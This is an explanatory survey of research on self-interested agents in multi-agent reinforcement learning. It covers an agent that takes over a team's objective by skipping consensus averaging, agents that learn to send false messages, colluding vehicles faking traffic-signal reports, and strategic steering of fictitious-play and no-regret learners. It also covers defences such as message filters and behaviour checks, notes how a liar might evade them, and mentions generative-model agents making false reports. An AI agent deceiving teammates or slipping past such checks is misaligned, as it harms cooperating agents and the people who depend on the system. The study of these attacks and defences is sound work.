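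The argument requires the policy step $\beta_t$ to shrink faster than the estimate step $\alpha_t$, so that the estimates have time to catch up with the current policies. For example, $\alpha_t = t^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_t = t^{-0.9}$ meet the conditions. After a thousand steps the policy step is about an eighth of the estimate step, and after a million it is about a sixty-third. The policies eventually change so slowly relative to the estimates that Theorem 1 can treat them as fixed. The averaging is faster than both because its weights never shrink. In a cooperative team, this ordering ensures that the agents agree on their estimates before they learn accurate ones, and learn accurate ones before they change their policies. If one agent ignores the others' estimates, the others therefore adopt its estimates before they change their policies.

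### What the theorems assume

Exactly one agent deviates, and it sends the same values to all its neighbours. With two such agents, the cooperative ones would settle on a compromise. If agent 2 in the scalar example also ignored its neighbours' values, agent 1's estimate would converge to 8, halfway between 4 and 12. This suggests a second motive to deviate, since an owner who suspects that another agent is ignoring its neighbours can limit the damage by having their own agent do the same. If every owner did so, the agents would again learn separately, each maximizing its own return.

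The network must be connected on average over time, so that the deviating agent's estimates can reach everybody. They can travel through cooperative agents, which include them in the averages they pass on. An agent with no path from the deviating one would be safe from this attack, but in a cooperative team it also couldn't learn about that agent's rewards. The sparsity of the network affects how fast the takeover happens, but the theorems describe only the limit and don't give the time it takes. Researchers have derived finite-time results for decentralized actor-critic learning without an attack, for instance in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026). A similar analysis with a deviating agent would show how long an operator has to notice the attack.

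The proof depends on linear estimates more than the attack does. Zhang and colleagues explain that this kind of learning can fail to converge with nonlinear estimates, even when no agent deviates, so it is hard to prove where the estimates end up. The averaging works the same way on a neural network's parameters.

The theorems also do not establish how much the team loses by pursuing one member's objective. The loss is small if the agents' interests coincide. The theorems do not guarantee that the deviating agent gains, either, because the policies reach only the neighbourhood of a local optimum of $J_j$, which could in principle be worse for agent $j$ than what it would have earned in a cooperative team.

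### The grid simulation

Figura and colleagues tried the attack on five agents moving on a 6 by 6 grid. Each agent has its own target square and can move in four directions or stay put. At every step it loses one point for each square of distance to its target, counted along rows and columns, and one for each agent it collides with. The five agents can be arranged in about 60 million ways, far too many for a table, so the researchers used neural networks with two hidden layers for the policies, the critics and the estimates of team reward. Every agent received every other agent's estimates, with weights of 1/5. Training lasted 200 episodes. Each episode started from random positions and ended after 1,000 steps or once all the agents had reached their targets.

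When all five agents cooperated, they learned near-optimal policies and reached their targets. When agent 1 skipped the consensus step, it learned quickly and reached its target. In the example pictured in the paper, none of the other four reached theirs, and their returns were much lower than when all five cooperated.

No agent was rewarded for making the other four fail. Agent 1's reward depends on its own position and on collisions. Once the others have adopted its estimates, they train to raise that reward, which they can do only by staying out of agent 1's way. Agent 1's reward is the same whether agent 2 stands on its own target or three squares away, so nothing in agent 2's training moves it toward its target. Agent 2 still receives its penalty for distance at every step, but that penalty no longer has a lasting effect on what it learns. An agent that wandered evenly over the grid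 would lose between 3 and 5 points per step, depending on where its target was, while an agent standing on its target would lose none.

The simulation is weak evidence about motive because agent 1 already did nearly as well as possible in the cooperative team, leaving little to gain except faster learning. Its gain was small despite the team's large loss because the agents had separate targets and little to compete over. An owner might cause this kind of damage without caring much about the benefit, for instance by switching off incoming messages to save bandwidth. Agent 1 could gain much more in a task with a scarce resource, or one where the other agents could do useful work for it.

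The results also don't measure the loss precisely. Figura and colleagues present them as learning curves and pictures of final positions, without a table or a stated number of training runs. The test extends the finding beyond the theorem to neural networks, but it uses one small task and a communication network in which the deviating agent reaches every other agent directly.

### Which training methods share the weakness

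The attack works only if agents repeatedly incorporate one another's estimates into their own. An operator can judge whether a training method is vulnerable by checking what the agents share during training and whether the updated estimates carry over to the next round.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a second algorithm, in which agents average critics that directly estimate the value of joint actions, and Figura and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to it. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) applies the idea to MADDPG, a popular deep-learning method that normally trains its critics centrally. Each agent instead trains a neural-network critic on its own reward, then averages the critic's parameters with those of the other agents. No theorem covers this version, but an agent that stopped averaging would have the same influence over the shared critic.

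Some methods average policies instead. In *Distributed off-Policy Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Policy Consensus* (2019), the agents seek agreement on a policy so that they don't have to reveal their tasks to one another. By the same argument, an agent that kept its policy fixed would draw the others towards that policy. This would be more direct, since the others would copy the agent's policy without estimating its goal.

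*Consensus-based Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Random Access Network Optimization* (Zhang et al., 2025) trains wireless devices to share a channel without a central scheduler. Each device decides when to transmit, and two that transmit at once lose their packets. To save communication, the devices exchange and average only their latest rewards, not their critics. In the scalar example, one round of averaging gives the right answer of 6 whether or not agent 3 listens, and the error never builds up if the agents start each step with new rewards. Several rounds per step bring the error back. If agent 3 doesn't listen, its weight rises from 33% after one round to 56% after two and 70% after three. Information needs several rounds to cross a sparse network, so the protection is weakest where the agents are far apart. A device could also overstate its reward, which works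 after a single round even if the device listens.

Methods with central training don't have this exchange. Lee and Panagou say that three widely used deep-learning methods, COMA, MAPPO and the usual form of MADDPG, typically rely on central training or a central estimate of value. A trainer that collects all the rewards can average them correctly, and no agent can displace the others' rewards by ignoring messages. If owners report their own rewards, one of them can still exaggerate, but the trainer receives each report separately and can compare it with what happened in the environment.

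Another way to remove the exchange is to make the team's reward public. Zhang and colleagues observe that when all the agents receive the same reward, each can estimate its value without hearing from the others. If a warehouse broadcasts the total number of parcels delivered, its agents don't need to reach consensus on rewards, though the owners give up some privacy and have to trust the count. Independent learners that each maximize their own reward also exchange nothing, but they have no team objective that a self-interested agent could take over.

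Securing the communication links doesn't stop a self-interested agent. Lee and Panagou prove that if agents relay one another's messages and compare the copies, the team's learning converges to the same result as it would without an attack, given linear estimates and a suitable network. But the proof assumes that every agent follows the algorithm and that the attacker can corrupt only a limited number of transmissions. A self-interested agent's messages arrive exactly as it sent them, so comparing the copies reveals no discrepancy.

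## When a trained team trusts false messages

If a single trainer sets all the rewards, no agent can take over the team's objective by ignoring its neighbours' messages. But centrally trained policies often rely on messages, and an owner can replace the software on one machine after deployment. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments with frozen teams, a self-interested agent exploited the others by sending them false messages.

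### How agents learn what to send

In these experiments each agent sees only the part of a grid around it and depends on the others to learn about the rest. A first neural network, the encoder, turns what the agent sees into a message, which is a list of numbers. The agent sends this to every other agent within range. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links between agents, combines the messages, and a final network uses the result to choose an action. The combining step is

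$$X' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k$$

Each row of $X$ is one agent's message. The matrix $S$ records who can hear whom, so $S^kX$ collects the messages that have travelled $k$ hops. $H_k$ holds the learned weights for that distance. If robots A, B and C stand in a line and can hear only their neighbours, B's message reaches A at $k=1$ and C's reaches A at $k=2$. The weights depend on the number of hops, not the sender's reliability, so a false message counts as much as a true one.

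The numbers in a message have no preset meaning. Training adjusts the encoder and the weights until the messages help the team earn more reward. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) explains why this works well when messages are continuous numbers. The channel effectively joins the agents into one large network, so learning signals can pass from a receiver's action back to the sender's encoder. If the agents exchanged discrete symbols instead, a sender would have to learn from rewards alone.

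### How the self-interested agent learns to mislead

The cooperative agents share one set of parameters, which stays fixed while agent $j$, the self-interested replacement for one of them, trains its own parameters $\theta^j$. It follows the policy gradient

$$g^j = \mathbb{E}\left[A^j(s)\sum_{i}\nabla_{\theta^j}\log \pi^i(a^i\mid z)\right]$$

where $z$ stands for the observations of all the agents and $A^j$ is agent $j$'s advantage. Whenever things went better than expected for agent $j$, it changes its own parameters to make what everyone just did more likely.

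The sum runs over all the agents, including those whose parameters agent $j$ can't change. Their choices still depend on $\theta^j$, because their networks take agent $j$'s messages as input. Suppose robot B turns left with probability 60% on receiving agent $j$'s current message, and 62% if agent $j$ changes one number slightly. If B's left turns leave more cells for agent $j$ to collect, the gradient update shifts $\theta^j$ towards producing the changed message. Over millions of steps, these small shifts can result in agent $j$ sending a false report.

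Blumenkamp and Prorok proved that following this gradient leads to a local maximum of agent $j$'s expected return, given a suitable critic and slow enough updates. To compute the gradient, agent $j$ must know exactly how the other agents' networks respond to a small change in a message. An outsider would find this hard to learn, but a team member already has a copy of the shared policy and can train against it in a simulator.

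### What the false messages were worth

All three tasks take place on small grids. In coverage, six agents explore a 24 by 24 map with random obstacles, and an agent earns a point for entering a cell no agent has visited. Split coverage has the same rule, but only cells in the right half earn points. The agents start in the left half and must pass through a single gap to reach the right half. In path planning, 16 agents cross a 12 by 12 warehouse where only one agent fits in a cell, and each earns a point for every step it spends at its own goal.

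| Average return | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Fully cooperative team without messages | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Cooperative agents, false messages on | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Cooperative agents, false messages blocked | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Self-interested agent, messages on | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Self-interested agent, messages blocked | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |

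In coverage, the cooperative agents' average fell from 67.1 to 45.6 when the self-interested agent could send messages, but only to 58.6 when it couldn't. The self-interested agent earned 103.7 with messages and 45.5 without them. Blumenkamp and Prorok report that it earned 128% more with messages than without them in coverage, 229% more in split coverage and 112% more in path planning. Its earnings with messages were 55%, 72% and 30% higher than the published averages for a cooperative team member.

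The published averages for the cooperative team can't be right in the two coverage tasks. Each newly visited cell gives one point, so the six agents' returns should add up to roughly the number of cells they visit. In split coverage, an average of 52.9 over six cooperative agents would require about 317 cells, but half of a 24 by 24 grid has only 288. The mixed team's returns add up to 265 both with and without false messages, and 265 divided by five is 53, so Blumenkamp and Prorok probably divided the cooperative team's total by five instead of six. The same correction brings the cooperative team's total in the other coverage task into line with the mixed teams' totals.

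With that correction, a cooperative member earns about 55.9 in coverage and 44.1 in split coverage. The private gain from deviating rises to 85% in coverage and 106% in split coverage, and the team loss shrinks from about a third to about a fifth. The path planning returns can't be checked the same way because they have no fixed total, but the same mistake would matter less with 16 agents. Correcting it would lower the average from 29.1 to 27.3 and raise the gain from 30% to 38%.

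The comparison with the silenced agent doesn't depend on this correction, and it shows a clear difference between the tasks. In split coverage, the five cooperative agents lost a total of 63.5 points to false messages, and the self-interested agent gained 63.3. In coverage, the others lost 65 and it gained 58. The test episodes in these two tasks were long enough for the agents to visit nearly every cell, so lying mainly changed who got the points. In path planning, the other 15 agents lost a total of 286 points, while the self-interested agent gained only 20. Agents in this task know where the others are heading only through messages, and a wrong belief about one agent's route can leave several stuck in the same aisle. So an operator can't infer the damage to a team from how much a self-interested agent stands to gain.

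The 128% probably overstates how much coverage the agent gained by lying. The plots suggest that Blumenkamp and Prorok trained the silenced agent with its channel open, and an agent trained without a channel would probably have scored more than 45.5.

### Decoding the messages

A message in these experiments is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, so the researchers trained another network, an interpreter, to reconstruct what an agent sees from the message it sends. They trained it on 50,000 examples from cooperative agents. In the mixed team, the coverage maps it reconstructed from those agents' messages matched the cells they had visited, but the maps it reconstructed from the self-interested agent's messages were false. In path planning, the self-interested agent's messages produced false goals.

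On its own, this is limited evidence of lying, because the interpreter can decode only the cooperative team's code and would also produce a wrong map from noise or a message in some other code. To address this, the researchers ran a second analysis, training an interpreter on the output of the graph neural network, which holds each receiver's combined picture of the map. When the self-interested agent's messages were turned on, the receivers' pictures showed the wrong cells as visited.

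Lazaridou and Baroni explain that a message may carry information about its sender without affecting anyone, so a study of communication should also measure whether receivers respond. Here the receivers' internal maps and returns both changed.

The self-interested agent did not learn to lie when the agents had nothing to compete for. Blumenkamp and Prorok placed it alone in one half of a divided map and the cooperative agents in the other, leaving the communication links intact. It learned to cover its own half, and blocking its messages did not change any agent's return.

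The policy gradient explains this result. If agent $i$'s actions don't affect agent $j$'s advantage, the term for agent $i$ in the gradient averages to zero, because making some of its actions more likely makes others less likely by the same amount. Training then gives agent $j$ no reason to mislead agent $i$. It also gives agent $j$ no reason to be truthful, so a team that needs information from an agent with nothing at stake still has to reward it for reporting.

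### Does retraining the team solve the problem?

In a further experiment, the cooperative agents resumed training in the presence of the self-interested agent, whose policy was now the frozen one.

| Average return after re-adaptation | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agents | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Self-interested agent | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

The team recovered almost completely. In both coverage tasks, its members did better than the corrected average for a fully cooperative team, because they now collected cells that the sixth agent would have taken. The self-interested agent scored 32.9 in coverage, below the 45.5 it scored when its messages were blocked, so the team must have learned to do more than ignore it. The team may have learned to use the false messages, since messages that are false in a consistent way still contain information about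 the agent's position and goal.

Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that adaptation neutralizes adversarial communication, but the self-interested agent couldn't adapt in turn. Its messages were still tuned to the team's old policies. An owner whose return had dropped by two thirds would retrain the agent.

In a follow-up from the same group, *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) defended a team on the same coverage task with a filter instead of retraining. Agents near each other see overlapping parts of the map, so their honest messages should agree, and more so the closer they are. The filter uses a statistical model of this agreement to estimate the probability that each neighbour is truthful, and gives less weight to messages from neighbours that are less likely to be truthful.

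The researchers tested the filter against an agent that had trained without it and another that had trained against it:

| Run | Self-interested agent's share of the map | Average cooperative agent's share | Map covered after 58 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative team, filter on | none | 16.4% | 70.4% |
| Agent trained without the filter, filter off | 43.1% | 10.0% | 44.5% |
| Agent trained without the filter, filter on | 13.6% | 17.0% | 64.9% |
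| Agent trained against the filter, filter on | 31.0% | 13.4% | 56.5% |

The shares are for a full episode of 345 steps. A share of 16.4% is about 57 cells, which fits the corrected average of 55.9 in the earlier study. The last column shows harm that does not show up in final returns. Six perfectly coordinated agents could cover the whole map in 58 steps. In that time, the undefended team with a liar in it covered less than half, about as much as agents that moved at random with a preference for new cells.

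An agent that hadn't trained against the filter got less of the map than it would have by cooperating, so it had no incentive to deviate. After training against the filter, an agent got nearly twice a cooperative member's share. Mitchell and colleagues didn't test this second agent with its messages blocked, so part of its advantage may come from racing for cells rather than from lying. Even so, testing only the first agent would have made the defence look complete.

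Retraining the agent against the re-adapted team would settle the question, but the re-adaptation study did not do this. The filter result suggests that the agent would recover some of its gain.

### Checking messages against behaviour

Both retraining and the filter depend on what messages normally look like. An alternative is to check whether the sender acts as though its message were true. Piazza and Behzadan (2023) built such a check in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*. It works during deployment and needs no further training.

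Each agent sends its observation in readable form along with the usual encoded message. The receiver, agent $i$, feeds the reported observation $o^j$ into its own policy to find out what it would do in the sender's place. It then watches what the sender does, $a^j$, and uses its critic to estimate how much worse that action is:

$$\hat\rho = \hat V\left(o^j, \pi^i(o^j)\right) - \hat V\left(o^j, a^j\right)$$

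If the difference exceeds a threshold, the receiver counts the action as inconsistent with the report. Suppose a robot reports unvisited cells to its east and visited ones to its west, then heads west. This would be a poor choice if the report were true, so the receiver trusts the robot less. Trust starts at 100% and moves up or down after each step, depending on the sender's record in the current episode. The receiver uses this trust level as the probability of accepting the next message.

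Piazza and Behzadan tested the behaviour check on the coverage task with one self-interested agent and three cooperative ones. In their plotted results, the check performed about as well as a simple message filter trained for the purpose. When the cooperative agents then re-adapted to the self-interested agent, their honest messages changed, and the filter began to reject many of them. The behaviour check continued to work because it doesn't depend on how the messages look. In a separate run, they made the self-interested agent send correct messages, and the team did about as well as when the agent sent nothing, so most of the damage had come from the false messages rather than from competition for cells.

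The check wrongly distrusted honest agents more often than it wrongly trusted the liar. Wrongly distrusting honest agents matters in a team that needs its messages, because in split coverage the cooperative team's return fell by about a quarter without any messages. Both kinds of error became less frequent as evidence accumulated during an episode, so the protection is weakest at the start, when trust is still at 100% and most of the map is unclaimed.

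The method also requires each agent to see what the others do, and either to share their policy or to be able to evaluate it. Piazza and Behzadan assume that a third party verifies every agent's location.

No agent was trained against the check. Such an agent would have to behave as though its lies were true. To support a false report about the east, for example, it would have to head east and give up the cells in the west. But it could choose lies that don't affect its own next move, such as lies about cells far away from it. It could also behave consistently for a while and save its lies for when they would help it most.

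Small lies are even harder to detect. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of agents built on generative models, describes an experiment in which one agent reports the values of grid cells to another, which picks first. Of 128 reports, 72 were false. The reporting agent rarely invented extreme values. It mostly changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2, which was enough to make the other agent choose worse cells and leave the better ones. Because the reporting agent picks from the remaining cells, its choice reveals little about whether it lied.

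### Traffic signals that rely on vehicles' reports

False reports can also come from outside the team. A learned traffic-signal controller uses the number of waiting vehicles to choose which direction gets a green light, and in some designs the vehicles report their own presence by radio. Drivers want short journeys, so each one has a reason to exaggerate how many vehicles are waiting.

In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated 493 vehicles on a map of Monaco with 30 signalled junctions. The signals' policies were frozen, and the vehicles couldn't inspect them. Thirty randomly chosen vehicles colluded, and at every junction each could claim to be up to ten vehicles. They learned when to exaggerate through a shared reward for reducing the group's average waiting time. They also shared part of their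 neural networks, and those approaching the same junction exchanged messages.

| What the 30 vehicles do | Their waiting time | Their travel time | Other vehicles' travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 15.33 s | 83.26 s | 121.84 s |
| Always claim to be ten | 1.95 s | 69.84 s | 134.58 s |
| Learn without sharing networks or messages | 1.68 s | 69.55 s | 130.01 s |
| Learn as a coordinated group | 1.15 s | 69.07 s | 138.10 s |

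The coordinated group cut its waiting time by 92.5% and its travel time by 17%. It did better than vehicles that always made the largest possible claim in all five of the groups that Qu and colleagues drew at random, because uncoordinated liars interfere with each other. If two vehicles approach a junction from different directions and both claim to be ten vehicles, their claims cancel out, whereas a coordinated pair can let one go first.

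But coordination contributed little to the total saving in travel time. Vehicles that always claimed to be ten, without any learning, achieved about 95% of it. Coordination mattered more when the vehicles could exaggerate less. In one group that could claim at most two vehicles each, always claiming two left the average waiting time at about 15 seconds, no better than honest reporting, while the trained group reduced it to 10.4 seconds.

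The other 463 vehicles lost far more time than the group saved. Their journeys took 16 seconds longer on average, or about 7,500 seconds in total, while the lying vehicles saved about 430 seconds in total. The harm varied a lot depending on which group lied, and with one of the five groups, the other vehicles' journeys were slightly shorter than under honest reporting.

Qu and colleagues also varied the size of one group and found that the average saving shrank as more vehicles joined, from 19.0 seconds with five colluders to 13.9 with 30. They conclude that collusion becomes less effective as the group grows. Their results suggest a different explanation for most of the drop. The colluders' travel time hardly changed, at 69.0 seconds with five and 70.6 with 30. The time the same vehicles would have taken if they had been honest changed more, falling from 88.0 seconds to 84.5, because the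 vehicles that joined later had less waiting to save. So this experiment gives little reason to expect that lying will stop saving drivers time once many of them do it, at least up to 6% of the traffic.

The researchers recommend strict vehicle certificates, anomaly detection and frequent updates to the signals' policies. Frequent updates could help because colluders might need a year or more of real driving to learn their strategy, but such updates would do little against the crude rule, which requires no learning. Certificates address the problem more directly, because one vehicle needs several identities to pass as ten vehicles.

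A single source of false reports can be enough. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, studied a learned controller at one junction in Cologne, again in simulation. The attacker sees only its own approach road and which light is green, and can only add vehicles to the reported queues on that road. It may be a compromised reporting device or a transmitter with several false identities. In the version that they analyse most closely, it trains an imitation of the controller and uses this to choose its reports. These are the average waits when it can add up to ten vehicles to each of two lanes:

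| Reports from the attacker's road | Wait on that road | Wait on the other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Random exaggeration | 1.1 s | 9.2 s |
| Guided by an imitation of the controller | 1.7 s | 14.8 s |
| Always the maximum | 2.1 s | 18.3 s |

The false reports work by getting the attacker's road more green time. Under the guided attack, its light was green 66% of the time, up from 46%. Always reporting the maximum did at least as much damage, and even full access to the controller's network made little difference as long as the attacker could only lengthen its own queue. Keeping the controller's policy secret would therefore give almost no protection.

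Saleh and colleagues are mainly interested in disruption, so they count random exaggeration as a failure. But it is the best of the three strategies for a self-interested driver, halving the wait on the driver's own road. Always reporting the maximum saves a tenth of a second and hurts everyone else twice as much. Even the best saving is only about a second, and everyone else on the same road gets it too. The motive to lie is much weaker here than in Monaco, where an honest driver spent 15 seconds waiting, but the harm to others is still large.

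The controller analysed in detail was one of the more vulnerable ones. The attack raised the average wait over the whole network from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds with that controller, and from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds across five others trained separately. With conventional fixed-timing signals, the average wait on the same traffic was 38.9 seconds. A city that switched back to fixed timing to avoid false reports would have longer average waits than one that tolerated this particular attack, though it would treat the roads more equally.

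### When a false report has a price

The drivers in these studies face no penalty for exaggerating. Controllers that allocate electricity or computing time can charge for what they provide, and a suitable charge can make lying unprofitable.

The gain from lying depends partly on the size of the system. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, a 2026 theoretical study, examines an electricity market that follows fixed rules, rather than learning, and plans for the next day using participants' reports of their demand. For households that only consume electricity, the gain from misreporting shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so quadrupling that number halves the gain. For prosumers, which also produce electricity, the gain persists however large the market becomes. The study proposes a penalty for reports that are far from those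 of the population. The penalty brings reports closer to true demand and cuts the last-minute imbalance between supply and demand roughly tenfold, but it also charges honest participants with unusual needs.

In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that learns to accept or reject tasks arriving one at a time, such as cars at a charging site or jobs at a computing centre. Each owner reports how much the task is worth, how long it will take and what resources it needs. The researchers searched for profitable lies at different stages of training. At the worst stage, an owner could gain by lying in 43% of the situations they checked when the network had no constraints, and in 29% when the only constraint was that reporting a higher value never hurt an owner's chances.

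Their own design combines two rules. First, the network's structure guarantees that a higher reported value can't reduce the chance of acceptance, and that a longer duration or larger demand can't increase it. Second, an accepted owner pays the lowest value the network would have accepted for that duration and demand, whatever value the owner reported.

Suppose this threshold is 5 for a charging session. An owner who values the session at 8 pays 5 and gains 3, and reporting 20 wouldn't change that. An owner who values it at 3 could get the session by reporting 6, but would pay 5 and lose 2. Overstating the time needed can only raise the threshold, and understating it leaves the car without the charge it needs. Truthful reporting is therefore never worse than lying. Dehghan and colleagues prove this for every setting of the network's parameters, so it holds however training turns out. They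 also searched for profitable lies and found none.

The guarantee didn't greatly reduce performance. In a test with four types of resource, the design achieved 97.8% of an upper bound calculated with full knowledge of future arrivals, compared with 89.0% for serving tasks in order of arrival. On another of the five test problems, it reached only 81%.

The proof assumes that each task has a different owner, who appears only once and can't misstate the arrival time. A company with many vehicles doesn't fit this assumption. It could report a low value for one car to keep the charger free for a more valuable one due an hour later, and the payment rule doesn't discourage this.

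## When agents keep learning, a strategic agent can steer them

When Blumenkamp and Prorok let a cooperative team keep training alongside a self-interested agent, the team recovered most of the performance it had lost. But continued learning creates another weakness, because an agent that knows the rule by which another agent learns can choose its actions partly to influence what the other learns. It can do this without a message channel or access to any other agent's critic.

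### Leaders, followers and fictitious play

Researchers mostly study this in repeated games. In each round, the players choose actions and receive payoffs from a table that never changes, so learning is the only link between rounds.

A player's strategy may be a single action or a mix, in which it picks actions at random with fixed probabilities. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) publicly commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) then plays its best response. A leader that can commit to a mix earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium, since it could commit to its equilibrium strategy.

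Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, is the classic learning rule for such games. Each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. A player needs to know only its own payoffs. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021) point out in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that the rule wrongly assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed. If all players follow the rule, their frequencies still converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and in games where all players receive the same payoff. In some other games, the frequencies never converge.

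### One strategic player against one learner

Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework*, asked what happens if one player knows the whole payoff table and stops following the rule. In their two-player example the strategic player chooses a row and its opponent, which uses fictitious play, chooses a column. Each cell gives the strategic player's payoff first:

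| | L | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 6, 10 | 10, 7 | 8, 2 |
| D | 5, 1 | 15, 8 | 7, 9 |

The strategic player moves first in each round, and the opponent responds to all of the strategic player's moves so far, including the latest. If both use fictitious play and the strategic player opens with U, the opponent answers L, and neither has a reason to change. The strategic player gets 6 per round and the opponent gets 10. If the strategic player instead plays D every time, the opponent settles on R and the strategic player gets 7 per round, the most it can earn by committing to a single action.

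The strategic player would most like the opponent to play B, but B isn't the best response to either row alone. It is the best response to some mixes of the two. Let $p$ be the share of rounds in which the strategic player has chosen U. The opponent then expects these payoffs:

$$L:\; 10p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 9p$$

$$B:\; 7p + 8(1-p) = 8 - p$$

$$R:\; 2p + 9(1-p) = 9 - 7p$$

B is at least as good as L when $8-p \ge 1+9p$, which means $p \le 7/10$. It is at least as good as R when $8-p \ge 9-7p$, which means $p \ge 1/6$. As long as the share of U stays between 1/6 and 7/10, the opponent plays B, and the strategic player earns

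$$10p + 15(1-p) = 15 - 5p.$$

The strategic player earns most at the bottom of the range, $p = 1/6$, where it gets 14.17 per round, more than twice its payoff of 6.

When the strategic player chooses U exactly 1/6 of the time, the opponent is indifferent between B and R, and Vundurthy and colleagues assume that it breaks the tie in the strategic player's favour. This assumption matters little because choosing U 17% of the time would make B strictly better for the opponent and still earn the strategic player 14.15.

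The order of the moves matters much more. The strategic player can repeat the sequence U, D, D, D, D, D. Because U comes first, U's share never drops below 1/6, and the opponent plays B in every round after the first. If U came last instead, its share would be below 1/6 in five rounds out of six. The opponent would play R in those rounds, and the average payoff would be only 7.5.

No other plan does better in this game over the long run. The strategic player gets at most 10 in a round with U and at most 15 in a round with D, so a plan that ends with U's share at 1/6 or more can't average above 14.17. If the share drops below 1/6, the opponent switches to R, and the strategic player gets at most 8 per round until the share recovers.

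To find such a plan in another two-player game, the strategic player goes through the opponent's actions and, for each one, finds its own most profitable mix among those that make that action the opponent's best response. Each search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Vundurthy and colleagues describe the result as better than the Stackelberg payoff, but they compare it with the payoff of a leader that commits to one action. A leader that could announce a mix would also get 14.17. The strategic player doesn't need to announce its mix, because the opponent learns it from experience.

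### What the opponent loses

The opponent gets 7.83 per round when the strategic player steers it, 2.17 less than the 10 it gets at the equilibrium. The strategic player gets 8.17 more than at the equilibrium. The average over both players rises from 8 to 11, so a tester who included the strategic player in the average would report an improvement.

The loss also depends on how the baseline run begins. Mutual fictitious play gives the figure of 6 if the strategic player opens with U. If it opens with D, the opponent answers R, and the frequencies drift towards a different equilibrium, in which the strategic player chooses U one time in six and the opponent chooses B one time in six and R otherwise. There the strategic player averages 8.33 and the opponent 7.83. Against this baseline, the private gain is 5.83 and the opponent loses nothing. The strategic player chooses U just as often when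 steering as in this baseline, but gains by timing its moves so that the opponent always prefers B.

The opponent is right about the frequencies, and B is its best response to them, but it could do better by refusing to play B, and only that way. If it always played L, U would become the strategic player's best choice, and the opponent would get its payoff of 10 again. Fictitious play doesn't allow this or any other form of punishment.

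Two or more opponents also respond to one another, which makes the best plan hard to compute. Vundurthy and colleagues therefore propose a plan that may not be optimal. The strategic player repeats one action until its opponents settle, then mixes in more profitable actions as often as it can without making any opponent switch. In two examples with two opponents each, this raised the player's payoff from 3 to 5.78 and from 3.89 to 8.57. In the first example, playing the same mix in a bad order gave only 3.67. In the second, the player stopped using the original action entirely once its opponents had settled.

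In some games, everyone gains when a strategic agent leads. For example, two hunters may be able to catch a stag only together, but each has fallen into the habit of hunting hares alone. If one of them is strategic, it can keep going after the stag until the other's counts of past moves make joining in look better than hunting hares.

### Better learning rules limit the gain

Many learning algorithms offer a stronger guarantee than fictitious play, called no regret. Over a long run, such a learner earns on average at least as much as the best single action would have earned against the same opposing moves. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a strategic player can still earn almost the leader's value against such a learner, which is the most a leader could earn by committing to a mix of actions. The proof requires that none of the learner's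 actions is redundant.

In the game above, if the strategic player chooses U at random 17% of the time, B earns the learner 0.02 more per round than R. A learner that kept choosing R would build up regret, so whatever algorithm it uses, it has to play B in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The strategic player can therefore earn 14.15 without knowing the algorithm.

Sometimes it can earn more than the leader's value by changing its play over time. Deng and colleagues show this for learners that mostly choose whichever action has the best total so far, a group that includes several popular algorithms. In the following game, $\varepsilon$ is a very small positive number and the strategic player again chooses the row:

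| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's value is 0. If the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, the follower chooses Mid and the leader loses 2. If it plays Bottom less often, it can't earn more than 0 from any column.

Suppose instead that the strategic player chooses Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half, the learner plays Left, which pays the strategic player nothing. By the end of that half, the learner's running totals are slightly above 0 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right. In the second half, Left's total falls below 0 almost at once, so the learner switches to Right, which pays the strategic player 2 per round. Mid would now pay the learner 1 per round, but its total needs all 500 rounds to climb back to 0. The strategic player therefore averages 1 per round over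 the whole game. At least when the number of rounds is fixed, this contradicts Vundurthy and colleagues' more general claim that the best plan against fictitious play always holds the opponent at one action.

Some learners prevent this extra gain. Deng and colleagues proved that a strategic player can't beat the leader's value in the long run if the learner also has no swap regret, meaning that it couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The learner in the example has swap regret because it would have gained by playing Mid every time it played Right. But a learner without swap regret still follows a leader. In Vundurthy and colleagues' game, it would end up playing B and getting about 7.83.

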